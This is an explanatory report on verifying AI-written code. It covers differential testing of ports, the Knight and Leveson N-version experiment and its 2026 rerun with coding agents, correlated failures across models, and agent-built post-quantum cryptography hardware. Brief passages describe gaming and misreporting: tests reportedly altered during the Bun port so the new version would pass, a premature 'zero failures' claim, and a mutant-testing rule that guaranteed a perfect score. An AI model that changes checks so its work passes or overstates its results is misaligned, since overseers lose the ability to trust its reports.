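Errors in the AI-written scripts limited the results. Although 99.8% of the scripts ran, only 17.5% followed their altered grammar faithfully. Many miscalculated the padding or left out a rule. Kozyreva and Hoque blame such errors for all three misses. One miss was a verifier that accepted fewer than eight bytes of padding, which a faithful script would have tested. Stronger models might well do better, but the study used only one model.

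A bad script wastes test cases but doesn't cause false alarms as long as the oracle is right, which helps explain how such unreliable scripts found so much. The waste is easy to overlook because nearly all the faulty scripts produced varied output and seemed to work. The figure of 30,000 cases therefore greatly overstates how much testing took place.

### Checking a port against the original

Porting means rewriting an existing program in another language. Ports suit coding agents well because the old program can serve as the oracle for the new one.

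In early 2026, the Ladybird web browser project ported part of its JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, from C++ to Rust. The ported part translates JavaScript into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the engine carries out. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Ladybird's founder Kling (2026) describes directing Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The agents produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, which Kling estimates would have taken several months by hand.

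Kling required the bytecode from the two versions to match byte for byte. The Rust version had no regressions on the 52,898 tests in test262, a JavaScript conformance suite, or on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and checked that they produced identical output for every script they encountered. By the end of February, Ladybird had made the Rust version the default on all platforms.

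Comparing bytecode is stricter than comparing the results of signature verifiers, which only report whether a signature is valid. If the two versions produce different instructions, the bytecode differs even when the web page would look the same. Browsing also supplies a lot of code that nobody wrote as a test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks being able to compare output with that of a trusted program makes this kind of work "much more of a safe bet".

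The matching output showed only that the Rust code did what the C++ code did on those scripts, whether or not the C++ code was right. Kling put compatibility first and correctness "a close second", and the new code copies the old code's way of assigning storage for intermediate values. Ordinary websites contain few scripts written to attack a browser, so the two versions could still differ on attack scripts.

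The port of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, was much larger. Sumner (2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*) used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic, which owns Bun and so has an interest in reporting success, reports that Claude Code produced a million lines in less than two weeks and that all of Bun's existing tests passed before the developers adopted the new version. Nineteen regressions then came to light, and all have since been fixed. That is few for a million lines, but the test suite missed all 19 even though it contains a million assertions, according to Sumner, as quoted by Willison.

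According to heise's *AI Porting*, critics objected that some old tests were changed during the port so that the Rust version would pass. A changed test no longer shows that the new program behaves like the old one, even if there was a good reason to change it. The sources don't show whether a strict comparison like Ladybird's would have caught Bun's 19 regressions, and Bun's port was about 40 times the size of Ladybird's.

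The same approach could have caught Java's ECDSA flaw. If the developers had run Wycheproof's signatures through both the old C++ code and its Java replacement, they would have seen the new verifier accept an all-zero signature that the old one rejected. They would not have needed Wycheproof's published verdicts to notice the difference.

But comparing a program with its predecessor preserves old mistakes. McKeeman warned that the method flags every result that differs from the old one, even if the new result is correct. An agent told to match the old program exactly has to reproduce its bugs, and any bug it fixes counts as a failure.

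### When agreement is weak evidence

Comparison can't reveal an error that all the programs share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result, which they attribute to how differently compilers represent programs internally. Signature verifiers may vary less because their programmers often follow the same pseudocode. Verifiers written by AI models may also share other mistakes.

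All submitted implementations of the hash function BLAKE had the bug that dropped part of a message, so comparing them with each other would probably not have revealed it. Mouha and colleagues found it by comparing each program's outputs only with other outputs from the same program.

Disagreements between programs can also be misleading when a specification is vague. A tester may spend hours on a difference only to find that both programs comply. Villa and colleagues found that libraries that do not strictly follow a specification produce more of these false leads. Those libraries may need the most scrutiny, even though it is tempting to leave them out.

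New standards may also have few independent implementations to compare. McKeeman recommended waiting for more independent versions of Java before comparing them. NIST has validated dozens of ML-DSA implementations, but some of them may share code. Before version 5.9.2, for instance, developers could build wolfSSL to use the ML-DSA code in liboqs, an open-source collection of post-quantum algorithms. If a tester had compared the laptop's verifier with both liboqs and that build of wolfSSL, the two libraries' matching answers would have come from the same code.

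## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

A tester can avoid shared code by having several AI models each write a verifier from the standard. Their agreement is stronger evidence of a correct verdict if they rarely go wrong on the same inputs. Suppose two verifiers each give a wrong verdict on one input in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only one input in 100 million, so comparing their verdicts exposes nearly every error. The comparison can't reveal an error that both verifiers contain.

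Long before AI wrote code, engineers asked whether separately written programs fail independently, because *N-version programming* depends on it. This method runs several versions of a program and compares their outputs or takes a vote among them. The cost of several teams kept it rare, but coding agents make extra versions cheap.

### The experiment of 1986

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Airbus was already using two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

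Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 Pascal programs from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and reported 241 yes-or-no results. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests because a common set might have filtered out the shared errors the researchers wanted to study.

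The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight programs failed.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If program $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and the $N$ programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

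$$P_m = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. In $T$ tests the expected number of coincident failures is $\mu = T P_m$. If the observed number is $K$, then

$$z = \frac{K-\mu}{\sqrt{T P_m (1-P_m)}}$$

measures how many standard deviations $K$ lies above that expectation. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number for the 1986 programs at 127, about a tenth of what the researchers observed. The z-score was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

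Programs failed on the same inputs even when their programmers worked far apart. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. Some of the shared errors were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of their code differed, but the second program failed only on inputs where the first did.

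### Why some inputs defeat many programmers

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Its model defines the difficulty of an input $x$ as $\theta(x)$, the share of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on $x$. A program chosen at random then fails with probability $p = E[\theta]$, the average difficulty over all inputs.

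If two people work without any contact, both of their programs fail on a particular $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If programs failed independently, two would fail together with probability $p^2$. The actual probability is higher unless every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real task. For example, suppose 30% of programs fail on the same one input in 1,000, and none fail on the rest. On average, a program then fails on three inputs in 10,000. Independence predicts that two programs will fail together on nine inputs in 100 million, but they fail together on nine in 100,000, which is a thousand times as often.

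In the model, if fewer than half of programmers fail on an input, a large enough panel of programs will usually outvote the error. If more than half fail, adding programs makes the wrong answer more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried hypothetical cases. In one, getting the failure probability below $10^{-9}$ took 17 programs, compared with five under the independence formula.

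### The argument over what it meant

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students rejected the 1986 result as the product of careless classroom programming. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults and pointed to a UCLA project that had found only one identical pair among 82 faults.

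In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence, and that nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently. A NASA-led team had tested 20 programs, developed at four universities with a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought left little room for the programs to differ.

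Their critics overstated their conclusion. They said that reliability estimates that assume programs fail independently may be far too optimistic, but they did not say that N-version programming is useless.

The critics may still have been right about method. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and colleagues, who found far fewer coincident failures after improving the programmers' training and the specification. A better process can therefore reduce coincident failures, but anyone relying on separate versions has to measure how many remain.

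### The same task, given to coding agents

In June 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), running various models, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. This made 69 configurations, each of which produced one program.

Again, each program had to pass 200 tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 configurations, twelve failed to produce the required file, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. The 48 programs that passed were then run on a million random inputs.

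| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z-score | 100.5 | 29.2 |

For the agents' programs, $P_m$ was about 0.000115, so the expected number of coincident failures was 115.36, with a standard deviation of 10.74. The observed number was 429, which gives

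$$z = \frac{429 - 115.36}{10.74} \approx 29.2$$

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, and their failures coincided only 3.7 times as often as expected if they were independent, compared with ten times in 1986. But about three-quarters of the 115 expected coincidences come from one program that failed so often that it would overlap with others by chance. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, which is about 14 times as many.

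Nearly all the coincident failures come from a single group of inputs. The published counts of failing pairs and triples are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs (five in Pascal, five in Python and eight in Rust) failing on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of the 18 failed on no other inputs. The remaining ten coincident failures come from a separate pair of programs.

The 200 admission tests had little chance of stopping these programs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests with probability

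$$(1 - 0.000419)^{200} \approx 0.92$$

Even with 2,000 tests, such a program would get through 43% of the time.

### The wrong circle

The shared failures come mainly from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many of the programs computed the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three.

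The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In a flatter triangle, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. Take the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1). A circle centred on (4, 0) with radius 4 encloses them all. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −7.5) and a radius of

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 7.5^2} = 8.5$$

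If the specified radius is 5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle outputs that they don't. The mistake affects the answer only when the triangle is flat enough and the specified radius lies between the two circles' radii, so random tests seldom reveal it. A programmer who checked the code with an equilateral triangle would see it work.

The researchers attribute the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle error seems to be a mistake in geometry, since there is only one correct answer to whether the points fit. Two other conditions, involving angles, are better examples of ambiguity because they allow two methods that give the same result in exact arithmetic but differ in borderline cases when the program compares numbers with limited precision. Four of the 1986 students also made mistakes in borderline comparisons of angles.

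None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any input, so not every program made the mistake. Among the programs that did fail, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. Switching to another company's agent therefore helped only a little.

The experiment covers one small task and one program per configuration, so another run would give somewhat different counts. The specification has also been public for decades, and some of the models may have trained on solutions to it.

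### What a majority vote gained

The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed on the same input. Voting reduced failures, which they regard as strong evidence in favour of N-version programming.

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures in a million inputs | 387 | 131 |
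| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting works well against errors that only one program makes. The worst program alone contributes 218 to the single-program average of 387 failures, but two sound programs outvote it nearly every time. Voting removed far fewer of the failures caused by the shared error. Failures on the 419 inputs contribute about 157 to the average for single programs and 131 to the average for groups of three, which is nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

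A group fails on those inputs if it includes at least two of the 18 programs with the error. The number of such groups is

$$\binom{18}{2} \times 30 + \binom{18}{3} = 5{,}406$$

or 31% of all groups. A single program chosen at random has the error 37.5% of the time, so taking three programs instead of one barely improves the odds. Groups of five would still fail on these inputs about 27% of the time.

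### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more tasks. It tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions per problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases per problem.

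They compared solutions in pairs. If two solutions fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of the $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. For example, two solutions that each fail three of the ten ordinary tests should share an average of 0.9 failures. If they fail the same three, the pair's z-score is 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance in about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess overlap comes from some tests being harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee explain shared failures by such differences in difficulty, and these failures make comparing programs just as unreliable as shared failures with other causes.

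The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty solutions. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how its values were arranged. Programs can therefore fail on different tests because of the same mistake.

Majority voting raised the average share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.90 with three solutions and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, voting gave only about a quarter of the gain expected from independent failures. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models scored 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98.

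Both experiments found that failures overlapped far more than chance would predict and that voting still helped, but their researchers give different advice. The repetition's researchers recommend N-version programming with agents, while Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before paying for several. Part of the difference comes from what they counted. A mean improves greatly when voting removes 10,000 failures from one terrible program. Nogueira and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test, and by that standard voting raised the repetition's result from 56% to 68%. A user who picked any of the admitted Codex programs would have seen no failures even without voting, but would have needed a reliable oracle to know to pick one.

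The July study is stronger evidence that the problem is general, because it covers 224 tasks. But the tasks are short contest problems, and the researchers kept only those on which models often produced partly correct solutions and left out the largest frontier models. The stronger models in the study shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models might share even fewer, although solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

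### One AI's program as the oracle for another's

In the 1980s some engineers argued that they could make testing cheaper by running two versions of a program on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson objected that this assumes the versions fail independently, which is what needs to be tested. Two earlier experiments had treated matching outputs as correct, so they could not have detected an error that the versions shared.

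In the 2026 repetition, 18 of the 48 programs had the circle error. If a tester compares one of those 18 with another of the 48 chosen at random, there is a 17 in 47 chance, or 36%, that the second program has the error too. In that case the two programs agree on all 419 inputs, and more testing will never expose the error. If the tester compares the first program with three others chosen at random, the chance that all three share the error is about 4%.

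Investigating every disagreement is therefore much safer than taking a vote. In 27% of the groups of three, two programs had the circle error and one did not. A vote would choose the wrong answer on the 419 inputs, but a tester who investigated the disagreement would find that the lone program was right. The error would cause no disagreement only in the 5% of groups where all three programs had it. The tester would still need about 7,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting one of the 419.

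One of Knight and Leveson's critics objected that failures on the same input do harm only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce a majority answer has still failed. The critic's distinction matters for testing, however, because a tester who sees two different wrong answers can tell that there is a fault. The distinction doesn't help with the laptop's signature verifier, which can only accept or reject, so two versions that are both wrong about a signature will give the same answer.

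AI-written oracles may also be weakest on unusual inputs, where a verifier most needs checking because attackers look for such inputs. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped most on edge cases. Their problems did not involve cryptography, so the size of the effect may differ for cryptographic code.

A human-written program may be a better check on an AI-written program than a second AI-written one. Almeida and colleagues compared AI programs with contest entries that people wrote before AI coding tools became common, using three small arithmetic tasks. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, since comparing the two would then miss the error. One task asks whether one number divides the factorial of another. For this task, they looked at pools of programs with an average failure rate of one in 100,000. When one program failed, its partner also failed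 about once in 119 times if both were AI-written, once in 212 if both were human-written, and once in 407 if one was of each kind. If failures were independent, the partner would have failed about once in 100,000 times.

Mixed pairs also did best in most of the other comparisons. An extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model by Littlewood and Miller explains how this can happen. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties of an input for two different kinds of programmer, then

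$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is small if people and AI models find different inputs hard, and negative if each does better where the other does worse. In one task, some mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent.

Another task asks for the prime factors of a factorial in an exact layout. On 98 of the 99 tests, more than a fifth of the programs from commercial models failed, while most of the human-written programs passed every test. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models got details such as the output format wrong. If many AI programs share a misreading, comparing them with each other could make it look correct.

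The evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages reduces shared failures. Almeida and colleagues found that pairing AI programs in C++ and Java sometimes reduced them a great deal, but warn that their largest gains come from pools with few remaining faults, where one kind of fault can distort the figures. Nogueira and colleagues found only a small benefit, and the circle error appeared in all three languages in the repetition.

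Some developers already use parallel AI-assisted versions as checks. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a drawing application, for platforms including Rust, Swift and Python, in about 120 hours of evening work. But all five follow the same 23,000-line specification, so a mistake in it could reach all of them without making them disagree.

Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, suggests that AI models may share weaknesses much as people with similar training do. Thomas wants more research before anyone claims that methods such as N-version programming are adequate for safety-critical uses.

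An established library that people wrote before coding agents became common is a better oracle for the laptop's verifier than a second agent's program, though it can contain old errors. A new standard may have no such library, and many of the "human-written" implementations that appear will also contain AI-written code.

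## What got past the tests when agents wrote cryptographic code?

Being able to run an established library helps only if the agent acts on the results. Every agent in Alquwayfili's file-signing experiment could run OpenSSL, but in 12 of the 160 attempts with smaller models, the agent wrote a program that passed the local test and failed the external ones.

### Errors that the agents left in place

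Eight of those 12 programs came from one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It produced 30 programs that compiled, and OpenSSL could not read the public key from any of them. In one attempt, the agent received feedback from the study's checker that OpenSSL had rejected its keys. The agent read documentation, tested signing and verifying within its own program, and left the code unchanged when that test passed.

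Another agent did repair a mistake. Its signer left out the context label that its verifier required, so the program rejected its own signatures, which a local test was enough to reveal. After the repair, OpenSSL still could not read the program's keys.

That program failed 18 of the 40 final checks, but it did not have 18 separate bugs. If OpenSSL can't read a program's keys, it can't use them to make the signatures that later tests need, so those tests fail too. Alquwayfili suggests testing the exchange of keys first.

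All four trials with stronger agents succeeded, although in one of them GPT-6 Astra's program failed 19 checks the first time the agent called the checker. The program passed all 40 on the second call, and the whole trial took less than six minutes. Qwen3-Coder received the same kind of report but often left the fault in place.

The test setup also greatly affected the results. One model, Qwen3.8, produced 36 fully correct programs in 40 attempts when it could take in about 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, but only four with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and nothing else changed. An overseer who relies on a model's published success rate therefore needs to know how the testers ran the model.

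The task was one small program, and OpenSSL was the only outside implementation. Alquwayfili notes that even a perfect score would not show that a program conforms to the standard or resists side-channel attacks.

### A signing error that known answers missed

A much larger project, in hardware, had a reference program to check against from the start. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how one developer directed Claude agents to build a plug-in card that runs ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The researchers work at Lucid Motors, a carmaker, and EYL, which makes the card. The card's main chip is an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure by writing code that describes them. The card can also create private keys and use them on the chip, so the computer it plugs into, the *host*, holds them only in encrypted form.

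An early version passed all its known-answer tests despite an error in its signing circuit. The circuit had to check that certain numbers were not too large before accepting a candidate signature, but it made its decision just before the last one or two arrived from memory. The error could change the result only if none of the earlier numbers was too large. In the case that exposed it, the fifth candidate had a single oversized number, the last of 1,536. The card accepted that candidate, whereas a correct signer would have continued to the eighth.

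A randomised run of about 84,000 checks also missed the error, and according to the project's log, someone then claimed "zero failures" too early. In a later run, the signature on one message failed verification. The team misdiagnosed the fault twice before showing that this message triggered it every time.

After the repair, the card ran for eight hours and passed 779,945 checks. In 301,343 of them it signed a message and verified the result. If those messages were a random sample, the failure rate for signing is below about one in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

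Park and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that enlarging a fixed set of test vectors would not have closed the gap. NIST had already published ML-DSA examples chosen to trigger particular rejections. The message that exposed the error could also become a fixed test, but it had to be found first, which random testing did.

The September paper concludes that people can trust such a design because of the checks it has passed, whoever wrote it. Within two months, the same team published evidence against relying on those checks alone.

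### Four flaws in a design that had passed

The team's next project was to move the design to a newer card with three times the clock speed and stricter requirements for protecting keys. Agents again did most of the work. The operator's recorded time was 19 hours over 15 weeks, excluding time spent waiting for the agents. In November, Park and colleagues reported that the original design contained four security flaws. None had caused a failure in the eight-hour run, although 37,738 of its checks gave the verifier tampered data to reject.

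The new card also did well in testing. It passed all 85 of the 285 NIST test cases that it could run, but none of those 85 checked whether it signs or verifies correctly. The card signs and verifies only 32-byte messages with an empty context label, and none of NIST's 180 cases for ML-DSA signing and verification has that form. The remaining 20 cases cover key checks that software on the host performs.

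To fill this gap, the team produced 484 known answers on which two independent implementations agreed. The card passed them all:

| Type of known answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Signature to produce | 121 |
| Valid signature to accept | 121 |
| Signature with a modified message, to reject | 121 |
| Signature checked under the wrong key, to reject | 121 |

Half of these are negative tests, but they could not reveal that the original verifier lacked two kinds of rejection check. One was the size check on the numbers in $z$, which libcrux had also got wrong. The other was a check on the format of the *hint*, a part of the signature that helps the verifier rebuild the commitment. All 242 negative tests used a wrong message or key, so the commitment would not match and the verifier would reject them even without these checks.

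Agents found the missing checks while reviewing which of the verifier's checks the NIST vectors reach. Any project's developers can review their own tests this way without running anything.

The other two flaws affected *wrapped* keys, which the card encrypts so that the host can store them. The first let two parts of the chip use a shared hashing circuit at the same time. The second let the host choose a value that the card should have chosen itself. Either flaw could let malicious software on the host recover a wrapped key. The card's outputs remained correct, so comparing them with another implementation's would not have revealed either flaw. An auditing agent found the first with the help of simulations, and the second was found through a redesign and a security review.

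All four flaws went unnoticed for 7 to 13 weeks of the new project, until agents running Claude Opus 5.5 found them. The stronger model may explain the discoveries, but the team was also introducing systematic reviews at about that time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The repairs have limits. A safety rule stops the operators from sending malformed signatures to the physical card, so only simulations show that the new verifier checks work. Wrapped keys are also still not secret from the host, because the prototype derives its wrapping key from an identifier that the host can read.

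Park and colleagues also describe other mistakes that got past the agents. In one, the software on the host sometimes waited 30 seconds for a verification result. All 484 answers were still correct, and the problem was noticed after about seven weeks only because an agent had predicted in writing how long the run should take. In another, startup software that would have misconfigured part of the processor passed three rounds of review, and agents working on a later task noticed the mistake before anyone used the software. The researchers chose which mistakes to describe, so these examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

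### How many small faults the tests caught

Agents in this workflow had to show that each automatic check could fail. They gave it an input it should reject and made deliberately altered copies, or mutants, of the code it tested. If a mutant passed the check, they improved the check until it caught the mutant. In their last runs, the checks for the host software caught all 402 mutants.

This rule guarantees a perfect score, so the score gives little information about other faults. One test suite for the program that updates the card's stored software killed all 66 of its mutants, but the program's recovery procedure could not run after a failed start. Review agents found this fault before anybody used the program on the card.

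For a more independent measure, the team used a tool that changes one random bit in the compiled circuit. It made 399 mutants of three modules, and the tests caught 303, or 76%. A further check proved that 19 of the 96 mutants the tests missed behave exactly like the original and that 22 behave differently, but it was inconclusive for the other 55.

If all 55 undecided mutants change the circuit's behaviour, the kill rate among mutants that matter is

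$$\frac{303}{399-19} = \frac{303}{380} \approx 80\%$$

If none of them does, it is

$$\frac{303}{399-19-55} = \frac{303}{325} \approx 93\%$$

The true rate lies between these two figures, but it varied a lot between modules. The next table gives the raw rates, which still include equivalent mutants. The team later made 50 fresh mutants of each module to measure the effect of some new tests.

| Module | First mutants | Fresh mutants, old tests | Fresh mutants, old and new tests |
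|---|---|---|---|
| Transform used to multiply polynomials | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| ML-DSA verifier | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| ML-KEM decapsulation | 53% | 48% | 74% |
| All three | 76% | 71% | 81% |

Half of the first 399 mutants were in the transform, the best-tested module, which raised the overall rate. Giving the three modules equal weight lowers it from 76% to 71%.

The tests did worst on decapsulation, the step that recovers the shared secret key from a ciphertext. None of the tests measured for this module checked that it returns a substitute key when someone has altered the ciphertext, and the surviving mutants exposed this gap. The omission is important because an attacker can send altered ciphertexts at will. The project had a whole-system test that covered this case, but the mutant experiment did not include that test.

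One agent then spent an hour and 43 minutes writing five new tests aimed at the gaps. It took the expected answers from the standards and other published sources instead of from the circuit's own output, so an error in the circuit could not affect them. The new tests killed 13 more of the 50 fresh decapsulation mutants, raising the total from 24 to 37, or 74%. Three of those 13 were not detectable at the module's outputs, and without them the rate would have been 68%.

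The agent knew the random seed that would produce the fresh mutants, but according to its log, it generated them only after finishing the tests. The five new tests revealed weaknesses in the old tests but no new bugs, since the unchanged design passed all five.

Mutants of this kind also differ from the flaws that mattered most here. Changing one bit alters existing logic, but the original verifier was missing some checks altogether. A test suite could catch every mutant of that verifier and still not reveal the missing checks.

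### What AI reviewers found, and where

Because agents had found the missing checks by reading the code, the team tested how reliably other agents could do the same. In the first experiment, 54 new sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the original card's code, with no access to the project's notes. The team assigned half to the verifier and half to the key-protection circuits. Every session found both flaws in its part, typically within about six minutes. A plain request to review the code worked as well as a detailed prompt.

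The team had chosen those two parts knowing that they contained flaws. In a second experiment, 12 sessions received the whole design without being told where to look:

| Flaw | Plain request | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hashing circuit | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Value chosen by the host | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Missing hint checks | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Missing size check on $z$ | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

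The detailed prompt included claims about the design that pointed towards both flawed parts, so the plain request is the better test of whether agents can find the flaws unaided. With only six sessions, the chance of finding the missing size check with the plain request could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. If the chance is one in six, and sessions succeed or fail independently, it would take 17 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. Reviewing each part separately would probably cost less.

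Agents running this same model originally found all four flaws, so the experiments can't show how many flaws the model misses altogether.

To get round this, the team used a script to plant eight new flaws in the second card's code, four in the verifier and four in the key-protection circuits. Each was a one-line change that left the normal functional tests passing. The team ran five review sessions for each flaw and specified which part to review. The flaw was found in all 20 verifier sessions but in only 3 of the 20 key-protection sessions, and two of the four key-protection flaws were never found.

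Reviewers also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 sessions on unaltered key-protection code. An overseer would have had trouble using these reviews, since false alarms on clean code were at least as common as discoveries of planted flaws. All three described the same problem, which another circuit outside the files under review prevented. Narrowing a review helps the agent find flaws but can leave out the code that makes something safe.

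The researchers suggest a possible reason for the difference between the original and planted flaws: in the original key-protection flaws, entire safeguards were missing, while each planted flaw slightly changed an existing one. They did not test this explanation. Their lead agent had also predicted ranges for 15 of the results, and 10 of those predictions were wrong, so even an agent that knew the project well could not tell how well such reviews would work.

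### Formal checks of key protection

The same team used formal verification for the key-protection circuits. It checked, for example, that the shared hashing circuit never has two users at once. The tools considered every possible input from the host, found a violation in the original design almost immediately, and proved that the new design satisfies the property. When the team removed one safeguard, the proof failed, as it should have.

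The team traced every signal that feeds the value the host could choose. In the original design, the host controlled one of the sources. In the new design, the only source was the card's random generator, though the team did not check whether this also holds when the card converts keys stored in an older format.

Formal checks flagged all four of the planted key-protection flaws, compared with 3 of 20 review sessions. The checks were bound to catch all four, because the team kept a planted flaw in these circuits only if it made a formal check fail. Catching two of the four depended on a check that the team had added for the experiment. Ordinary testing, in the form of simulated security tests, also caught three of the four.

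The result shows that an automatic check for a security rule can catch violations that a reader overlooks, but someone still has to think of the rule. The proof about the hashing circuit covers only simultaneous use, so it doesn't rule out secrets leaking in some other way.

All these results come from one design, one operator and one family of AI models, with no comparison team of human engineers. Agents wrote the code and most of the project records, judged whether the review sessions had succeeded, and drafted the paper, which the researchers then revised. The team set its experiment plans in advance but kept them on its own computers, with no outside record of the date. However, much of what it reported counts against its own tests and earlier conclusions, so deliberate exaggeration is less of a worry.

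### A missing check in Cloudflare's login library

Experts can also fail to notice a missing check when they read AI-written code line by line. In early 2025 Cloudflare released a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. The company said the library was "largely written with the help of Claude" and that security experts had reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards.

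When a user approves an app, the OAuth server sends the user's browser back to the app's web address with a code that the app later exchanges for access. The server must check that the app registered this address, or an attacker could have the code sent to a different site. It should check both when the user approves the app and when the app exchanges the code.

Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) discloses that the library made only the second check and calls the first "the much more important" one. An attacker could impersonate someone who had already approved an app and then visited a malicious website, but only if the service approved repeat requests automatically, as many do. Cloudflare rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it.

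Ordinary logins worked because honest apps use their registered addresses. A single test with an unregistered address would have revealed the flaw, and the OAuth standard covers this mistake at length. According to the disclosure, the library's author knew about the requirement and "thought about it a lot" during the design, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code. The flaw can't be blamed on Claude alone, since it also got past the person directing the work and the expert review.

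A second flaw became public on the same day. OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the library skip a check called PKCE, which confirms that the app finishing a login is the one that started it. Again, legitimate logins showed no sign of the flaw.

The case suggests that reading every line is a poor way to notice a missing check, unless the reviewer works from a list of required checks. But two flaws in one library don't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code. Human programmers dropped a similarly basic check when they rewrote Java's ECDSA verifier, and Claude has improved greatly since early 2025.

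### Code that works but is not secure

Benchmarks suggest that this gap between working code and secure code is common. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on writing the server side of web applications. The researchers ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs in 62% of cases. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the working programs.

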